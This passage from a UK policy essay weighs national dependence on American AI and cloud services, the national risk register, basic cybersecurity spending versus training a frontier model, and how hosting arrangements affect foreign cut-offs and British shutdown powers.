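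The distinction affects what organisations prepare for. Quinn writes in *MPs Demand Action Over UK Reliance on Foreign Tech* that chronic risks do not require emergency plans. A cyber attack plan is also a poor substitute for a plan for foreign sanctions, because under it a hospital might restore its systems from a backup with another American cloud company. Berry explains in the letter that after a foreign sanction the backup cannot use the same technology from the same country. Some German emergency authorities already keep openDesk, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's office software, for this purpose.

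The June order strengthened the MPs' case by providing an example. A useful entry would still have to specify a scenario, which would be difficult to choose. Losing two new AI models for 18 days would barely qualify as a national emergency. Losing Microsoft's email and logins for a month clearly would, but it is much less likely. Ministers might also dislike publishing a plan for hostile action by their closest ally, though they could describe the risk without naming a country, as they did with the proposed rules on risky suppliers.

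Runaway AI has a similar place in the register. In February, the minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Hansard, he answered that the 2025 edition already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all risks under review. Neither part of Boost's problem therefore had its own emergency scenario.

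Adding an entry to the register would not fund a backup or determine the supplier. Open Rights Group's *MPs call for publication of secret documents that outline chronic risks* records that Berry herself supports a strategy to build up British technology. The same analysis would help Boost's procurement policy, because a buyer who knew which services would fail first could decide where a preference was worth the cost.

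### A pound on security or a pound on training

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that, for a country with limited resources, a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure "almost certainly buys more protection today" than one spent on training a model. The basic security they have in mind includes installing updates promptly, protecting passwords and watching networks for intruders.

The paper's evidence comes mainly from how attackers break into systems. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent carried out most of the operation, but it exploited familiar weaknesses and succeeded in only a few cases. The paper also cites tests that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack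 on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt, though none had finished it.

That last finding is out of date. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four closed models had completed their simulated attack by August, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts each. The network was weakly defended, and no security team responded to the intrusion. The newer result makes basic security more urgent, but it does not show how well these models would do against a properly protected network.

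The NCSC's latest annual review, published in November, supports the paper's account of real attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a system open to the internet, a deceptive message, a misused account or a weakness in remote access. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* adds that the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack.

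These figures show where attackers get in, but not how much security a pound buys. The closest evidence is an older claim that businesses with the government's Cyber Essentials security certificate were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance (NCSC, 2024). Careful businesses are more likely to seek a certificate, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, basic security is clearly a better use of an extra pound than training a frontier model, because the pound can pay for a security update this week, whereas the model provides no protection until someone has spent billions on it.

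Comparing basic security with access to existing models is harder, because defenders increasingly use AI for basic security work, as government teams did when they searched departments' code for flaws. Basic precautions also have limits. In October, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Even organisations that had installed every update the week before were exposed until the fix arrived, though those that installed it quickly were exposed for less time.

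The paper's claim holds for protection against hackers today, and is a good reason not to divert security budgets to a British frontier model. But it does not address Boost's worry about a foreign cut-off, because a hospital with perfect passwords and fully updated software would still lose its email if Microsoft had to close the account.

### Both halves of the problem

A model that a British operator runs in Britain is easier for ministers to shut down and harder for a foreign government to withdraw. How much protection this gives depends on who holds the model's parameters.

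| Arrangement | What a US order could stop | What a UK shutdown order could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's service, hosted in the US | The whole service | Little beyond British users' access |
| American company's data centre in Britain | The whole service | The data centre |
| Sealed copy with a British operator | Updates, and the model itself if its licence needs renewing | The operator and its machines |
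| Downloaded open-weight model with a British operator | New versions from American developers | Each copy in Britain that officials can find |

In the earlier example of an AI agent attacking hospitals, local hosting would help only if the attacker was using the British copy. It would not let the UK shut down an attacker's machines in Virginia.

Open-weight models also make the two aims conflict. The more copies British organisations keep, the less damage a foreign cut-off can do, but the harder it becomes for ministers to shut every copy down. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, which makes it dependable but is also why AISI describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model as irreversible. Britain could reduce the conflict by running its largest fallback models at a few known sites with tested shutdown equipment. That would not control copies held by criminals,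 and the sites would need backups of their own.

For frontier AI, this approach addresses both halves of Boost's problem better than buying British does. A preference for British suppliers cannot produce a British frontier model, and a British company reselling an American model would lose access to it in a cut-off. A stored open-weight model would keep working, and ministers could order its British operator to shut it down. Sealed copies of the best closed models would be better still, but Britain cannot count on getting them.

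Buying from a British company can still help. An American order could reach Amazon in Slough even if its machines ran an open-weight model, so the fallback needs an operator outside American jurisdiction. That could be Civo, a French company or a public data centre. The Surrey paper offers no direct replacement for email, logins and ordinary cloud services, and Boost's concern about suppliers still applies to them. These services also need working alternatives outside American control, which British companies could provide in some cases.

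Turobov, whose Bennett School post proposed the quota for British firms, argues that what matters in choosing between these options is "the locus of control, not the source of technology". A government that can use AI only on one supplier's terms is renting access, and the supplier can change those terms. If the government controls the data and infrastructure, it can inspect the systems it uses, decide where sensitive data goes, change suppliers, influence technical standards and combine foreign technology with British products.

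By this test, a Chinese open-weight model on an NHS-controlled server may give Britain more control than a British company's chatbot that sends every question to OpenAI. The NHS could keep the Chinese model running whatever Beijing decided, though it would have to check the model carefully before trusting it. Legal control would not be enough without machines to run the models. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that countries relying on rules alone remain vulnerable to a withdrawal like the one in June.

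Origin still affects whether Britain can get newer versions of a model, because the developer and its government decide whether to release them. Turobov's quota also gives origin more weight than his principle suggests, because it would reserve public contracts for firms that are British-owned and based in Britain. A French company running an open-weight model in London would not qualify, even if it gave the NHS full control of the model and had no American owner, staff or supplier that Washington could order to stop the service.
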